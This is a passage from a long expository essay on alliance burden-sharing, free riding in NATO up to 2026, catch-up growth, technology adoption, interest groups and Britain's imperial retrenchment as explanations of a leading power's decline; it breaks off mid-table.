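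### The evidence from the 1960s

If the theory is right, larger allies should spend larger shares of their incomes on defence. In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its gross national product on defence, and Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. Across the fourteen NATO members with armed forces, Olson and Zeckhauser found a moderate but statistically significant rank correlation of 0.49 between national product and the share of it spent on defence.

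The main exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy of the fourteen but the second-highest burden, at 7.7 percent. It was fighting to keep Angola, and that war had nothing to do with NATO. Without Portugal the correlation rises to 0.73. There is good reason to exclude it, since the theory is about shared defence, but removing the case that fits worst improves almost any correlation.

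The allies' shared depots and pipelines provide a better test, because each country paid a negotiated percentage of any addition. In 1960 the United States paid about 74 percent of the allies' combined military budgets but only 37 percent of the cost of this infrastructure. Smaller countries tended to spend larger shares of their incomes on it than larger ones did. The same governments behaved differently under this different rule, as the theory predicts. But the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, so some smaller allies were also paying for something they would own.

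### From alliances to the world economy

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made a similar argument about the world economy in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought an open world economy needed one country to stabilise it by buying goods that others could not sell elsewhere, lending abroad in bad times, and providing emergency credit in a financial crisis. In Kindleberger's view, the depression was so deep and long because Britain could no longer do this after 1929 and the United States was unwilling to.

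Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory, the theory that the world economy is open and orderly when one state dominates and becomes less so as that state's lead shrinks. This matters for theories of decline because it implies that the leader keeps paying for an order that helps others catch up. But the interwar depression is only one case, and it had other possible causes, including the gold standard and mistakes by individual central banks.

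Duncan Snidal challenged the theory in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). He noted that a country can close its market to others, so free trade is not a true public good, and that a powerful leader can force weaker states to contribute. More importantly, he argued that a group of smaller states could supply the good together.

Suppose a stable monetary system costs 60 a year and is worth 70 to the leader and 12 to each of ten smaller states. The leader pays for it alone, and the others ride free. If its value to the leader falls to 40, the leader will no longer pay for everything. But the system is still worth 64 to the leader and any two smaller states together, so they could share the cost and all come out ahead. Six smaller states could do the same without the leader, since the system is worth 72 to them together. The smaller states now have a reason to pay, because the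 system would otherwise collapse.

A leader's decline may therefore make burden-sharing fairer without destroying the order. But each of the ten smaller states would rather let others pay. Snidal shows that cooperation could replace a hegemon, which refutes the claim that a hegemon is necessary. He does not show how often cooperation will emerge.

### Later tests of free riding

In the simple model, an ally half the size of the leader pays nothing. But in 1964 West Germany spent 5.5 percent of its national product on defence, with an economy less than a sixth the size of the American one. In the 1980s, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler helped develop a more realistic version, the joint-product model. In it, the same military spending buys deterrence, which all the allies share; conventional protection, which is spread thinner over a longer front; and private benefits, such as control of a colony.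 *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler 1993) surveys both models.

In the example, suppose that Little's own forces also help it keep order at home, and that this is worth $5 - q$ for each additional unit, where $q is the number it already has. Little then buys 2 units and Big cuts its purchases to 12, so Little now pays a seventh of the cost. The larger such private benefits are, the closer each country comes to paying for what it gets.

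Murdoch and Sandler tested this by examining how each ally's spending responded to spending by the rest of the alliance. In 1967 NATO adopted a strategy of flexible response, which relied more on conventional forces and less on the threat of immediate nuclear retaliation. Troops in Norway can't also defend Turkey, so the joint-product model predicts less free riding after the change. In a 1984 study, Murdoch and Sandler found signs of this, though the Soviet threat and the allies' economies also changed during the period.

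John Oneal's *The Theory of Collective Action and Burden Sharing in NATO* (1990) found that the relation between size and burden weakened greatly from the alliance's early years into the 1980s. He attributed this partly to Greece, Turkey and Portugal, which armed for their own purposes, and partly to closer cooperation among the other European allies.

A weaker correlation does not prove that free riding has declined, because small and medium-sized allies may all be doing it. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, therefore tested whether allies free ride separately from whether free riding depends on size, by measuring how each smaller ally's spending responded to changes in American and Soviet spending. They found that the smaller allies did free ride, but the larger ones among them did so no less than the smallest. This supports the claim that the leader carries an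 extra burden, but not the prediction that burdens rise steadily with size.

Evidence from other alliances is weaker still. According to a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, summarised in PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances*, problems with earlier tests left little reliable evidence that small members free ride. NATO may be unusual, because few alliances have lasted as long or had one member so much richer than the others.

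### What changed after 2014

By 2025, NATO members with larger economies no longer tended to spend a larger share of GDP on defense. Across the 31 members with armed forces, the rank correlation between GDP and that share was about zero, based on NATO's estimates. Poland and the three Baltic states spent a larger share than the United States, while Italy, Canada and Spain spent about 2 percent.

The American share of the total has also fallen. The 1964 figures below come from Olson and Zeckhauser's data, and the later ones come from NATO's, including the July 2026 forecasts reported in ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026). The figure for the American burden in 2026 comes from The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026).

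| | US share of allies' combined output | US share of their military spending | US defence burden | Other allies' defence burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 60% | 71% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| 2014 | 50% | 73% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2021 | 52% | 70% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 2025 | 52% | 59% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 52% | 57% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

The imbalance was larger in 2014 than in 1964, even though the American burden had fallen by more than half. By 2026 the imbalance was smaller than in any other year shown. That year the United States expected to spend about $850 billion in 2021 prices, and the European allies and Canada about $634 billion.

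At their 2025 summit in The Hague, the allies agreed to raise defence spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core military needs and 1.5 percent for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. Spain obtained an exemption, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit* (2026). By the Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO expected Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece to exceed 3.5 percent that year, but not the United States. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) described the European allies and Canada as "assuming greater responsibility for the Alliance's defence".

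The timing and geography of the allies' spending increases suggest a response to Russia more than to pressure from Washington. CSIS reports that spending by the European allies and Canada rose 33 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and another 54 percent in the three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Part of the second increase came from the admission of Finland and Sweden, but without them it would still have been about 48 percent. The countries near Russia spend the most, although Washington has pressed all the allies. American complaints are also too old to explain a sudden change by themselves. *Is European NATO Really Free-riding* notes that allegations of free riding have been common since at least the 1960s.

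But a threat alone would not lead ten very different countries to choose almost the same level of spending. DW lists ten allies, from Canada to Montenegro, that reported spending between 2.00 and 2.05 percent of GDP for 2025, just enough to meet the old target of 2 percent. They evidently cared about the target, partly because of American pressure. In the revised figures that ICDS reports, however, three of the ten had fallen short, and Albania had spent only 1.48 percent.

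Pressure may also work only when allies feel threatened. In *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (2023), the political scientist Brian Blankenship argues that allies are more likely to give in when they fear an outside enemy and believe that the United States might abandon them. This fits the simple model, in which Little will buy 3 units of its own to reach the 8 it wants if it expects only 5 of Big's 14 to come to its defence. Olson and Zeckhauser were probably right that appeals to fairness achieve little, but a credible threat to withdraw protection can achieve more.

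Such threats also make the guarantee less reliable, and so less of a deterrent to enemies. Associated Press' *NATO to skip a leaders' summit in Albania next year* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump arrived in Ankara having revived talk of taking control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and demanded "loyalty" over his war on Iran. Danish military spending per person had already risen by almost half in 2025. Russia is an obvious reason for that increase, but Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that suspicion between allies could enlarge an alliance's forces by giving each member more private reasons to arm.

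Washington has less leverage through NATO's shared budget. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in June 2026 that the United States' "annual NATO dues" would depend on other countries meeting their spending targets. He may have been referring to NATO's common funds, which totaled just over $5.2 billion in 2025. The U.S. share, about 14.9 percent, is less than a thousandth of the country's own military spending.

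Free riding continues, and some of it is now among the other allies. In November 2026, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said that a handful of countries were paying most of the cost of a scheme to buy American weapons for Ukraine, according to Report.az's *NATO chief urges allies to share cost of arming Ukraine more fairly* (2026). The allies had committed more than $10 billion to the scheme. Ukraine's resistance to Russia also benefits the allies that did not contribute.

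The key question for the overstretch thesis is whether the leader spends less when its allies spend more. In the example, Big can buy one unit fewer for every unit that Little buys. But American military spending rose by nearly $59 billion in real terms between 2022 and 2025, while allied spending grew by half. The United States may have been reacting to the same threats as its allies, and it might have spent even more without their increase. Still, there is little sign so far that allied underpayment kept the American budget high.

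### What the leader gets in return

The main objection to the public-goods theory is that it overlooks what the leader gets for itself. American forces protect American interests in Asia and the Middle East as well as Europe, so NATO's figures overstate what the United States spends on its European allies. Bases in those countries also help the United States fight elsewhere. A country that provides most of an alliance's forces usually has the most say over the alliance's policy. Blankenship argues that this creates a dilemma for the United States, because allies that can defend themselves have less reason to follow American wishes.

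Nobody has convincingly estimated the monetary value of influence, but researchers have estimated some of the other benefits. Host countries contribute directly to the cost of American bases. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Burden Sharing* (2021) that from 2016 to 2019 the United States spent $20.9 billion on its presence in Japan and $13.4 billion on its presence in South Korea, while Japan provided $12.6 billion and South Korea $5.8 billion. These contributions are significant relative to the cost of the bases but small relative to the whole American military budget.

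The dollar's international role is worth more. Foreign governments and banks hold dollars and US government bonds as reserves, which lets the United States borrow more cheaply. McKinsey Global Institute's *An Exorbitant Privilege?* (2009) estimated the net benefit at $40–70 billion in a normal year, or 0.3 to 0.5 percent of American GDP. Foreign demand also strengthened the dollar, which reduced the net benefit by hurting American exporters.

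The United States might keep much of this benefit without its alliances, since a large economy and deep financial markets also attract investors. In *Mars or Mercury?* (2017), Barry Eichengreen, Arnaud Mehl and Livia Chiţu tried to separate the effects of alliances from those of economic factors, using the reserves of 19 countries before the First World War. They found that a military alliance raised the share of a partner's currency in a country's reserves by about 30 percentage points. From this they calculated that an American withdrawal from world affairs could raise long-term US interest rates by as much as 0.8 percentage points. Federal debt is now roughly as large as a year's GDP, so the extra interest would eventually cost up to about 0.8 percent of GDP a year. This estimate assumes that governments today choose their reserves as they did before 1914.

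Daniel Egel and colleagues at the RAND Corporation used trade data to reach a much larger estimate in *Estimating the Value of Overseas Security Commitments* (2016). They calculated that halving American commitments would lower GDP by about $490 billion a year, more than three times the savings. The estimate relies on statistical links between trade and American treaties or troop deployments, which may exaggerate the effect because the United States has more reason to protect countries it already trades with.

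The American defence burden was probably disproportionate to its benefits for much of NATO's history, but it is hard to show that it still is. In 2014 the United States spent 2.3 percentage points more of its GDP on defence than its allies did, and the estimated benefits from the dollar cover at most about a third of that gap. In 2026 the gap is only about 0.7 points. The McKinsey estimate would cover roughly half of it or more, and the highest estimate based on alliances would cover all of it, before counting any influence or trade.

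These benefits affect the budget differently. Extra trade raises revenue only through taxes, and influence may bring in no money. Cheap borrowing helps the treasury directly, but it also makes new commitments easier to take on. If a government's alliances help it borrow cheaply, leaving them to save money could raise its interest costs.

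## How a leading power can decline without overspending

France, West Germany and Japan all grew faster than the United States in the decades after 1945, while spending less of their income on defence. All three also started out poorer and could copy what American firms had already worked out. This would have helped them grow faster whatever the United States spent on arms, so their lower defence spending was not necessarily the cause.

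### Catch-up growth

The leading economy has to pay for its inventions, including the ones that fail. A follower can buy machines that already work and hire people who know how to run them. Suppose that the leader's output is 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, while a follower's is 25 and grows by 5 percent. After $t$ years, the leader's share of their combined output is

$$s_t = \frac{100(1.02)^t}{100(1.02)^t + 25(1.05)^t}$$

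| | Start | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's output | 100 | 149 | 221 | 269 |
| Follower's output | 25 | 66 | 176 | 287 |
| Leader's share | 80% | 69% | 56% | 48% |
| Leader's share if it cuts military spending by 3% of GDP | 80% | 70% | 58% | 51% |

The follower overtakes the leader after about 48 years. The last row assumes, as before, that each point of GDP spent on the military lowers growth by 0.07 points, so the cut delays the overtaking by less than four years.

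The follower is unlikely to keep growing at 5 percent, however, because it has less to copy as it gets richer. A simple way to allow for this is

$$g_F = g_L + c\,\ln\left(\frac{y_L}{y_F}\right)$$

where $g_F$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of the follower and the leader, $y_F$ and $y_L$ their incomes per head, and $c$ the speed at which the follower learns. Its growth falls to the leader's rate as the two incomes converge, so copying alone never makes it richer per head than the leader. It can still become the larger economy if it has more people. A follower with four times the leader's population needs only a quarter of its income per head. If it starts at a sixteenth and first grows three points faster than the leader, it gets there in about 65 years.

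In a roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist David Kang uses this argument about population to explain why Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States but China is. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan reached 85 percent of American income per head and 71 percent of American output, while China's output is now about 65 percent of America's. The two Japanese figures must rest on different measures. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85 percent of American income per head would give it only about 43 percent of American output. If the 43 percent figure is used, Kang seems to be right about Japan.

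Catch-up is not automatic either. The economist Mancur Olson began a late essay, *The varieties of Eurosclerosis* (2010), by observing that incomes per head had not converged across countries as older growth theory predicted. In *Macroeconomic, Political and Institutional Factors of Economic Growth*, Zhorayev and He (2022) found that countries that started out poorer did grow faster, after controlling for other economic, social and political conditions. Both findings can be true if being poor helps a country grow only when it can use foreign techniques.

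### Why techniques spread

Gilpin saw diffusion, the spread of a leader's techniques to its rivals, as one of the main ways a dominant state loses its advantage. Other states imitate what works, and the leader's own merchants and firms profit from selling it to them. The economist Raymond Vernon described how this happens in commerce as a product cycle. A firm sells a new product at home and then exports it, until foreign firms learn to make it themselves and the original firm loses its monopoly profits.

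Cipolla stressed that for centuries techniques travelled mainly with the people who had mastered them. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) gives the example of France, which struggled to absorb new machinery during the Industrial Revolution because it lacked mechanical engineers as good as Britain's. Governments therefore tried to keep their craftsmen at home. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but by then Belgium, France and New England had their own mechanised textile industries.

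A ban of this kind can still benefit the leader. If the leader's productivity grows by 2 percent a year and a rival always uses techniques that are 20 years old, the rival's productivity stays at about 67 percent of the leader's. Lengthening the delay to 30 years lowers this to 55 percent. But the rival then grows as fast as the leader, and the gap depends on the leader continuing to invent. If the leader's growth fell to 1 percent, a rival 30 years behind would eventually reach 74 percent.

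### Who makes the most of a new technology

Copying cannot explain how a follower becomes more productive than the leader, as the United States did around 1900. The usual explanation is that the rising country dominates new, fast-growing industries ("leading sectors") and earns monopoly profits from them until others catch up. Ding thinks how widely a country uses a general-purpose technology matters more. Such a technology, electricity for example, keeps improving, has uses throughout the economy and makes other inventions more valuable. He also calls this "diffusion", but "adoption" is clearer because he means the spread of a technology through one country's industries.

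Ding tests the two explanations on Britain's rise from 1780 to 1840, the American overtaking of Britain from 1870 to 1914, and Japan's challenge to the United States from 1960 to 2000. For each period he works out what each explanation implies about the timing of growth, the source of the winner's advantage and the number of industries that benefit. He covers the American case in the most detail.

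| | If leading industries matter most | If wide adoption matters most | What Ding reports for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| When growth comes | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later | Electric motors supplied under 5% of factory horsepower in 1899 and 55% in 1919 |
| What gives the advantage | Inventing first | Using the technology in more industries | Britain built better machine tools, but in 1907 the US used over twice as much horsepower per hour worked |
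| Where growth appears | A few new industries | Many industries | Sectors linked to the "great inventions" supplied 29% of productivity growth in 1899–1909 |

The chemical industry fits the leading-sector explanation badly. In 1913 Germany made more than 85 percent of the world's synthetic dyes, and a year later the United States had only seven dye-makers. Yet the United States overtook Britain in productivity, while Germany only narrowed the gap. Ding credits the American system of making interchangeable parts with special-purpose machine tools, which spread from guns and sewing machines to bicycles, farm equipment and cars. American schools, universities and technical associations trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could adapt the tools to each industry.

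Steel is harder for Ding to dismiss, because American output rose from a fifth of Britain's in 1871 to 4.6 times Britain's in 1912. He answers that Britain had moved into better and more expensive steel while Germany dumped cheap steel abroad, but this explains little about the United States. His stronger and more general point is that foreign trade supplied only 8 percent of American national income in 1913, so profits from dominating export markets can hardly explain the country's rise.

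Machine tools may not explain all of it either. Ding notes that the industries using them were only part of manufacturing, which produced less than a quarter of national income. Other improvements could also have raised productivity across many industries.

Japan is the best case against the leading-sector explanation. Its firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries in the 1980s, but the country did not overtake the United States. Computers spread more widely through the American economy, where productivity surged in the 1990s. Kang's point about population might explain why Japan never had the larger economy, but not why it stopped gaining in productivity, which he attributes to complacency and a failure to reform.

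In his doctoral thesis, Ding also considers whether foreign threats or different national forms of capitalism explain these outcomes better. Neither explanation is overstretch, but defence budgets allow a rough comparison with it. Between 1870 and 1913, Britain's defence burden averaged 1.9 percentage points more than America's. If each extra point of spending lowered annual growth by 0.07 points, the difference would have left British output about 6 percent lower by 1913. Over the same years, the American economy grew from about the size of Britain's to more than twice its size.

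Ding's theory explains past transitions better than it predicts new ones. Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that if its effects take decades, a power transition is under way long before governments notice. Wei and Solingen add that Ding tends to infer which institutions work from the fact that a technology spread. They also ask whether AI might break the pattern by replacing workers. If AI could supply engineering skill, a shortage of engineers would hold back its adoption much less.

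### Interest groups in old, stable societies

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson, whose work with Zeckhauser explained free riding in NATO, suggested why a rich country might adopt new technology slowly. He treated economic growth as a public good. A group that campaigns for policies that help everyone pays for the whole campaign but receives only a small part of the gain.

If an industry that receives 1 percent of national income spends 5 on a campaign that raises national income by 100, it gains only 1 and so loses 4. If it instead wins an import restriction that brings it 10 and costs the country 100, its share of the loss is only 1, so it nets 9. A group that received half the national income would lose 40 from the same restriction. Small groups therefore have reason to seek privileges that cost the country far more than the groups gain.

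Such groups take time to organise, so a stable society accumulates them. Econlib gives the example of steel producers who win protection from imports. Other industries see their success and lobby for the same. As privileges build up, it becomes harder for new firms and techniques to displace old ones. Olson expected growth to slow in long-stable countries and to speed up where dictatorship or foreign occupation had destroyed the groups, provided stable government followed. This would explain the post-war growth of Germany and Japan. Unlike overstretch, Olson's theory also implies that a country with no foreign commitments can decline.

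Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found Olson's theory "generally but certainly not universally supported". Olson's own statistics came from the American states. Older states had more union members and slower income growth, and states with more union members also grew more slowly. He counted the age of the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War, reasoning that defeat had rebuilt their institutions.

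But catch-up growth predicts much the same pattern. The Southern states were poorer than the old industrial ones, and Germany and Japan were poorer than the United States after the war and had damaged economies to rebuild. Germany and Japan also spent little on their militaries for much of the period, so their growth fits the overstretch thesis as well. According to Heckelman, only a handful of studies tested directly whether groups accumulate over time. Most of the others examined how groups affect growth, or related stability to growth without examining the groups directly.

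*The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, a study published by the Mercatus Center, uses differences in the age of American states to estimate how much regulation slows their growth. It reports that a 10 percent increase in restrictions reduces a typical state's growth by about a seventh, for example from 2 percent to 1.7 percent. The method works only if a state's age affects its growth solely through regulation, and not, for example, because older states have less catching up to do. Because the study starts from Olson's hypothesis, it provides little independent support for it.

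Exceptions are also a problem for Olson's theory. According to *how rich countries die* (Greenspun, 2009), a blog post on his book, Olson attributes Switzerland's prosperity to a constitution that frustrates lobbies by making new laws hard to pass. But that constitution presumably also makes old privileges hard to repeal. When Olson wrote, he could point out that the United States had grown more slowly than France, Germany and Japan, but US productivity surged in the 1990s. Ding makes a similar objection to the broader group of theories that blame a leading power's rigid institutions, because they cannot explain why some leading powers keep their position.

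### Power transitions and long cycles

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski pictured world politics as a pyramid with one country at the top. In his power transition theory, large countries rise mainly by industrialising, so a leader with modest commitments can still lose its place when another large country industrialises. According to the theory, war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leader.

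George Modelski proposed that world powers rise and decline in cycles of roughly a century. Goldstein explains in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* that each cycle begins with a global war from which one world power emerges. Its authority then fades, competitors appear and another global war follows. Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have each been the world power, Britain for two cycles in a row.

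The global wars in this scheme began in 1494, 1579, 1688, 1792 and 1914. The gaps between them range from 85 to 122 years, so the next would begin between 1999 and 2036. Four gaps are too few for a much more precise prediction. Goldstein also objects that Modelski never explained why the cycle should last about a century. The theory does not exclude overstretch either, since Modelski himself described Portugal as straining to maintain a far-flung system from a small home base.

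Giovanni Arrighi belonged to the world-system school, which studies how leading states dominate a capitalist world economy. He argued that as competition lowers profits in trade and industry, investors in the leading country move their money into finance and end up funding its successor. Amsterdam fits this pattern quite well, because it remained a centre of investment finance after the Dutch had fallen behind Britain in shipping and trade. If Arrighi was right, finance flourishes before the leader loses its position. But a growing financial sector could also mean that a country is good at finance, so it is weak evidence of decline unless investment at home falls.

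### Telling the causes apart

Several of these processes can happen at once, but they should leave different traces.

| Cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Overstretch | Investment and growth fall after the defence burden rises, and recover after cuts |
| Catch-up growth | The leader grows as before, while poorer countries grow faster and then slow down |
| Slow adoption | The leader still invents, but many of its industries use new technology less than their foreign rivals do |
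| Interest groups | Growth is slowest where privileges are oldest, and improves after reform or upheaval removes them |
| Shift to finance | Capital moves from domestic industry into lending and foreign assets before the leader's share of output falls |

A rising defence burden may be a result of relative decline rather than its cause, as it was for country A in the first example.

The leader's falling share of output is even weaker evidence of overstretch. Suppose two leaders both grow by 2 percent a year while a follower grows by 5 percent. One would have grown by 2 percent anyway, but the other would have grown by 3 percent without excessive military spending. Both see their share fall from 80 to 48 percent in fifty years, so the decline alone can't show which was overstretched. Without the extra spending, the second leader's share would still have fallen to 60 percent, so overstretch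 caused only about 12 points of its 32-point loss. To tell the two apart, a historian could compare each leader with other rich countries that had few military commitments. If those countries grew just as slowly, military spending was probably not the main reason for the leader's slow growth.

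## Cutting commitments: Britain as the weary titan

A leading power in decline can try to bring its foreign commitments back within its means by cutting them or reducing their cost, which scholars call retrenchment. Britain is an especially useful case because it began to retrench while it still had the world's largest navy and empire, and continued for about seventy years.

In 1902 Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, told a conference of colonial prime ministers in London that "the weary Titan staggers under the too vast orb of its fate", and asked them to share the load. Britain was spending 29 shillings and 3 pence per head on its army and navy, not counting the war in South Africa. Canada spent 2 shillings, and New Zealand and the two largest Australian states spent a little over 3. Read's *Imperial Policy* reports that Chamberlain found little backing.

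Larger colonial contributions to defence would have helped Britain less than Joseph Chamberlain implied. Britain had about 41 million people, while Canada, Australia and New Zealand had about 10 million between them. If all three had paid for defence at the British rate per head, they would have contributed roughly £13 million more a year, about a fifth of what Britain spent.

### Output, ships and the South African War

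Britain was losing its industrial lead quickly. According to Works in Progress' *The Decline and Fall of Britain*, labour productivity in American industry was already 50 percent above Britain's in 1870 and double Britain's by the First World War. The next table uses figures for warship tonnage and shares of world manufacturing from Kennedy's book on the great powers.

| | 1880 | 1900 | 1913–14 |
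|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's share of world manufacturing | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| American share | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% |
| German share | 8.5% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| British warship tonnage | 650,000 | 1,065,000 | 2,714,000 |
| Next two navies combined | 471,000 | 882,000 | 2,290,000 |

Since 1889 Britain had followed a two-power standard, which required its navy to be at least as strong as the next two combined. It still met that standard by tonnage in 1914, but only by quadrupling its fleet. The size of the navy Britain needed depended on what other states built, as in the earlier example where country A insisted on outspending B by a fixed ratio.

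Ministers at first expected the South African War of 1899–1902 to cost about £10 million. It cost more than £200 million, roughly a tenth of a year's national income. Britain could afford this over nearly three years, but it was alarming that two small Boer farming republics had tied down so much of its army.

### How officials measured decline

Friedberg (1988), in *The Weary Titan*, studied how British officials recognised and responded to Britain's relative decline between 1895 and 1905. He divides the problem into industrial, financial, naval and military power. Different departments dealt with each, using different measures.

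Chamberlain judged industry largely by exports, which had grown slowly, and concluded that Britain needed tariffs favouring the empire. His opponents looked at total trade and national income, which were still rising. Both sets of figures were accurate, but neither directly compared British industry with its rivals. Chamberlain left the cabinet in 1903 to campaign for tariffs, and his side lost the 1906 election heavily.

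The Treasury, which tracked taxes and borrowing, warned that peacetime spending was near its limit, but that limit was largely political. In 1909 the government proposed higher taxes on the rich to pay for both battleships and old-age pensions, and secured them after a constitutional fight.

The Admiralty counted battleships, which made its standard easy to explain but did not settle which countries' fleets to include. In 1901 it still measured the fleet against France and Russia, and chose to leave out the fast-growing American navy. The army worried most about India. As Russia built railways towards Afghanistan, planners calculated how many troops it could bring to the frontier and asked for more than 100,000 men to match them, a reserve Britain did not have.

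No single body put these assessments together until ministers set up the Committee of Imperial Defence in 1902, and the committee did not cover industry. Friedberg concludes that England's rulers failed to understand and respond to the early evidence of erosion. That criticism is fair to their industrial policy but less fair to their diplomacy, which changed a great deal in a few years.

### Fewer possible enemies

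In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America, and it soon withdrew most of its forces from the region. In 1902 it made an alliance with Japan, under which each would help the other if it had to fight two powers at once. In the entente of 1904, Britain and France settled their colonial disputes. Above all, France accepted Britain's position in Egypt in return for British acceptance of its own in Morocco. Admiral John Fisher, who became head of the navy that October, scrapped or laid up some 150 old ships and moved the best battleships closer to home.

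The tonnage figures give a rough idea of how far diplomacy could reduce the navy Britain needed. In 1900 the two largest foreign navies, those of France and Russia, had a combined 882,000 tons. Without France and the United States, the two largest would have been Russia's and Germany's, with 668,000 tons. Britain could therefore have met its standard with a quarter less tonnage by no longer counting two countries as possible enemies.

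Naval estimates fell from about £37 million in 1904–05 to about £31 million in 1907–08, but Germany's building programme then drove spending back up. By 1910 the German navy had 964,000 tons. In 1912 the British government dropped the two-power standard and aimed for 60 percent more modern battleships than Germany. The estimates for 1914–15 exceeded £50 million, so Britain was spending more than before on a narrower set of commitments.

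Concentration also had a military drawback. A War on the Rocks review of Morgan-Owen's book on British war planning describes how the main fleet became tied to the Channel and the North Sea. The fleet had to guard against invasion because the army would probably be on the Continent, so Britain made less use of its traditional ability to strike elsewhere by sea.

The historian Niall Ferguson argues, contrary to the overstretch thesis, that Britain spent too little on its army and so failed to deter Germany. Britain could have spent more. Its average defence burden from 1870 to 1913 was about half a percentage point below the great-power average, and an extra half a point in 1913 would have raised the army's budget by roughly two fifths. But Britain planned to send only six infantry divisions to France, while Germany mobilised more than eighty, so two or three more British divisions would probably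 not have changed German plans. A much larger army would have required conscription, which no pre-war government was willing to introduce. Ferguson's argument is stronger as a criticism of Britain for promising France support without having the troops to provide it. That was a gap between commitments and forces, but one the economy could have paid to narrow.

### From the world wars to east of Suez

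The First World War cost far more than Fisher had saved, and Britain's national debt rose from about £650 million to more than £7 billion. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Britain accepted equality with the United States in battleships and let the Japanese alliance lapse. At its height, the Second World War took more than half of Britain's national income. In 1947 Britain left India and told the United States that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey against communist pressure, and the United States took over.

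Britain kept bases from Aden to Singapore for another two decades. Peden (2012) found that the Foreign Office and the departments responsible for the Commonwealth and the colonies were slow to accept a smaller world role. The failed attack on Egypt in 1956 changed less than people often suppose. From 1959, Treasury arguments about the economic effects of defence spending had more influence, as did Britain's slow population growth relative to that of the United States, the Soviet Union and the new European Economic Community.

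The Treasury's case was not obvious. According to an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Defence Budget*, defence took 8.0 percent of gross national product in 1954–55, and growth alone would have lowered that share to 6.3 percent by 1963–64 if spending had stayed the same in constant prices. But the same sum came to buy less. A review of another of Peden's works in Strategic Studies Quarterly reports his finding that the cost of weapons grew much faster than British output.

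The Labour government elected in 1964 planned to cut defence from about 7 percent of output to 6, but at first it hoped to keep most of the bases. It announced a full withdrawal from Malaysia, Singapore and the Persian Gulf only in January 1968, two months after it was forced to devalue the pound. Officials had understood the problem for almost a decade before they acted, and the delay was expensive. But withdrawing did not revive the economy. As Rostow pointed out, Britain kept falling behind while its defence burden shrank.

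### Did the empire pay?

If the empire earned more than it cost, giving it up would have made Britain's finances worse. Cain notes that the argument goes back to the 1840s. Economic historians took it up again in the 1980s, using company accounts and budget records.

*The Political Economy of British Imperialism* (Davis and Huttenback 1982) examined where British investors put their money from 1860 to 1914. The empire was not a major recipient until the end of the period. British firms there were relatively very profitable before 1880, but the advantage did not last. In a later book, Davis and Huttenback added that Britain's defence costs were disproportionately high. On their account, taxpayers bore the costs of an empire whose profits went to investors, so it mainly redistributed income within Britain. This matches the province example, in which whoever decides on a conquest does not pay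 for the garrison.

O'Brien (1988), in *The costs and benefits of British imperialism 1846–1914*, also doubted that Britain profited from its empire. According to IEA's *Imperialism is not the foundation of economic growth*, he estimated that the empire greatly increased British military spending. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura (1998), in *Balance Sheets for the Acquisition, Retention and Loss of European Empires Overseas*, compared the European empires. Every country with usable data had far closer links to the rest of the world than to its own colonies through trade, migration and investment income. They accept that Britain gained more from empire than most of its rivals did, but think that under free trade it could have had much of the same commerce without colonies.

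Avner Offer disputed both halves of the case in *The British Empire, 1870-1914*. He criticised how Davis and Huttenback calculated profits from company accounts, and argued that British defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. He also thought the colonies' small contributions reflected their different needs and matched the economic theory of alliances. Canada's 2 shillings per head is roughly what Olson and Zeckhauser would have predicted for a small member of an alliance whose largest member was going to build the fleet anyway.

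Kennedy also disputed O'Brien's account. O'Brien's main problem is estimating what Britain would have spent without an empire. Chamberlain told the colonial premiers that without one Britain could have cut its forces immensely, but he was asking them for money at the time. The navy's size depended on the French, Russian and later German fleets, and Britain imported most of its wheat, so it would have needed to guard its sea routes whether or not it ruled India. The saving would have come mainly from garrisons and colonial wars. A balance sheet that ends in 1914 also omits the roughly two and a half million soldiers whom India and the dominions supplied in the First World War. However, Britain might have had fewer enemies without an empire to defend.

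The dispute matters less for economic growth than for taxpayers. Even if the empire accounted for half of Britain's average defence burden of 2.6 percent, the earlier estimate of 0.07 points of growth lost per point of spending implies that British output would have been only about 4 percent higher by 1913 without that spending.

### Great powers in decline since 1870

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, asked whether other declining powers behaved like Britain. They ranked the great powers by GDP and found eighteen cases since 1870 in which one lost its rank to another for at least five years. *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their Belfer Center summary of the study, counts eleven to fifteen of these as retrenchment, depending on how strictly one defines it. States that fell faster retrenched more, and democracies were about as likely to retrench as other governments. War broke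 out near the time of the change in rank in one to four cases.

| Over five years | Declining powers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
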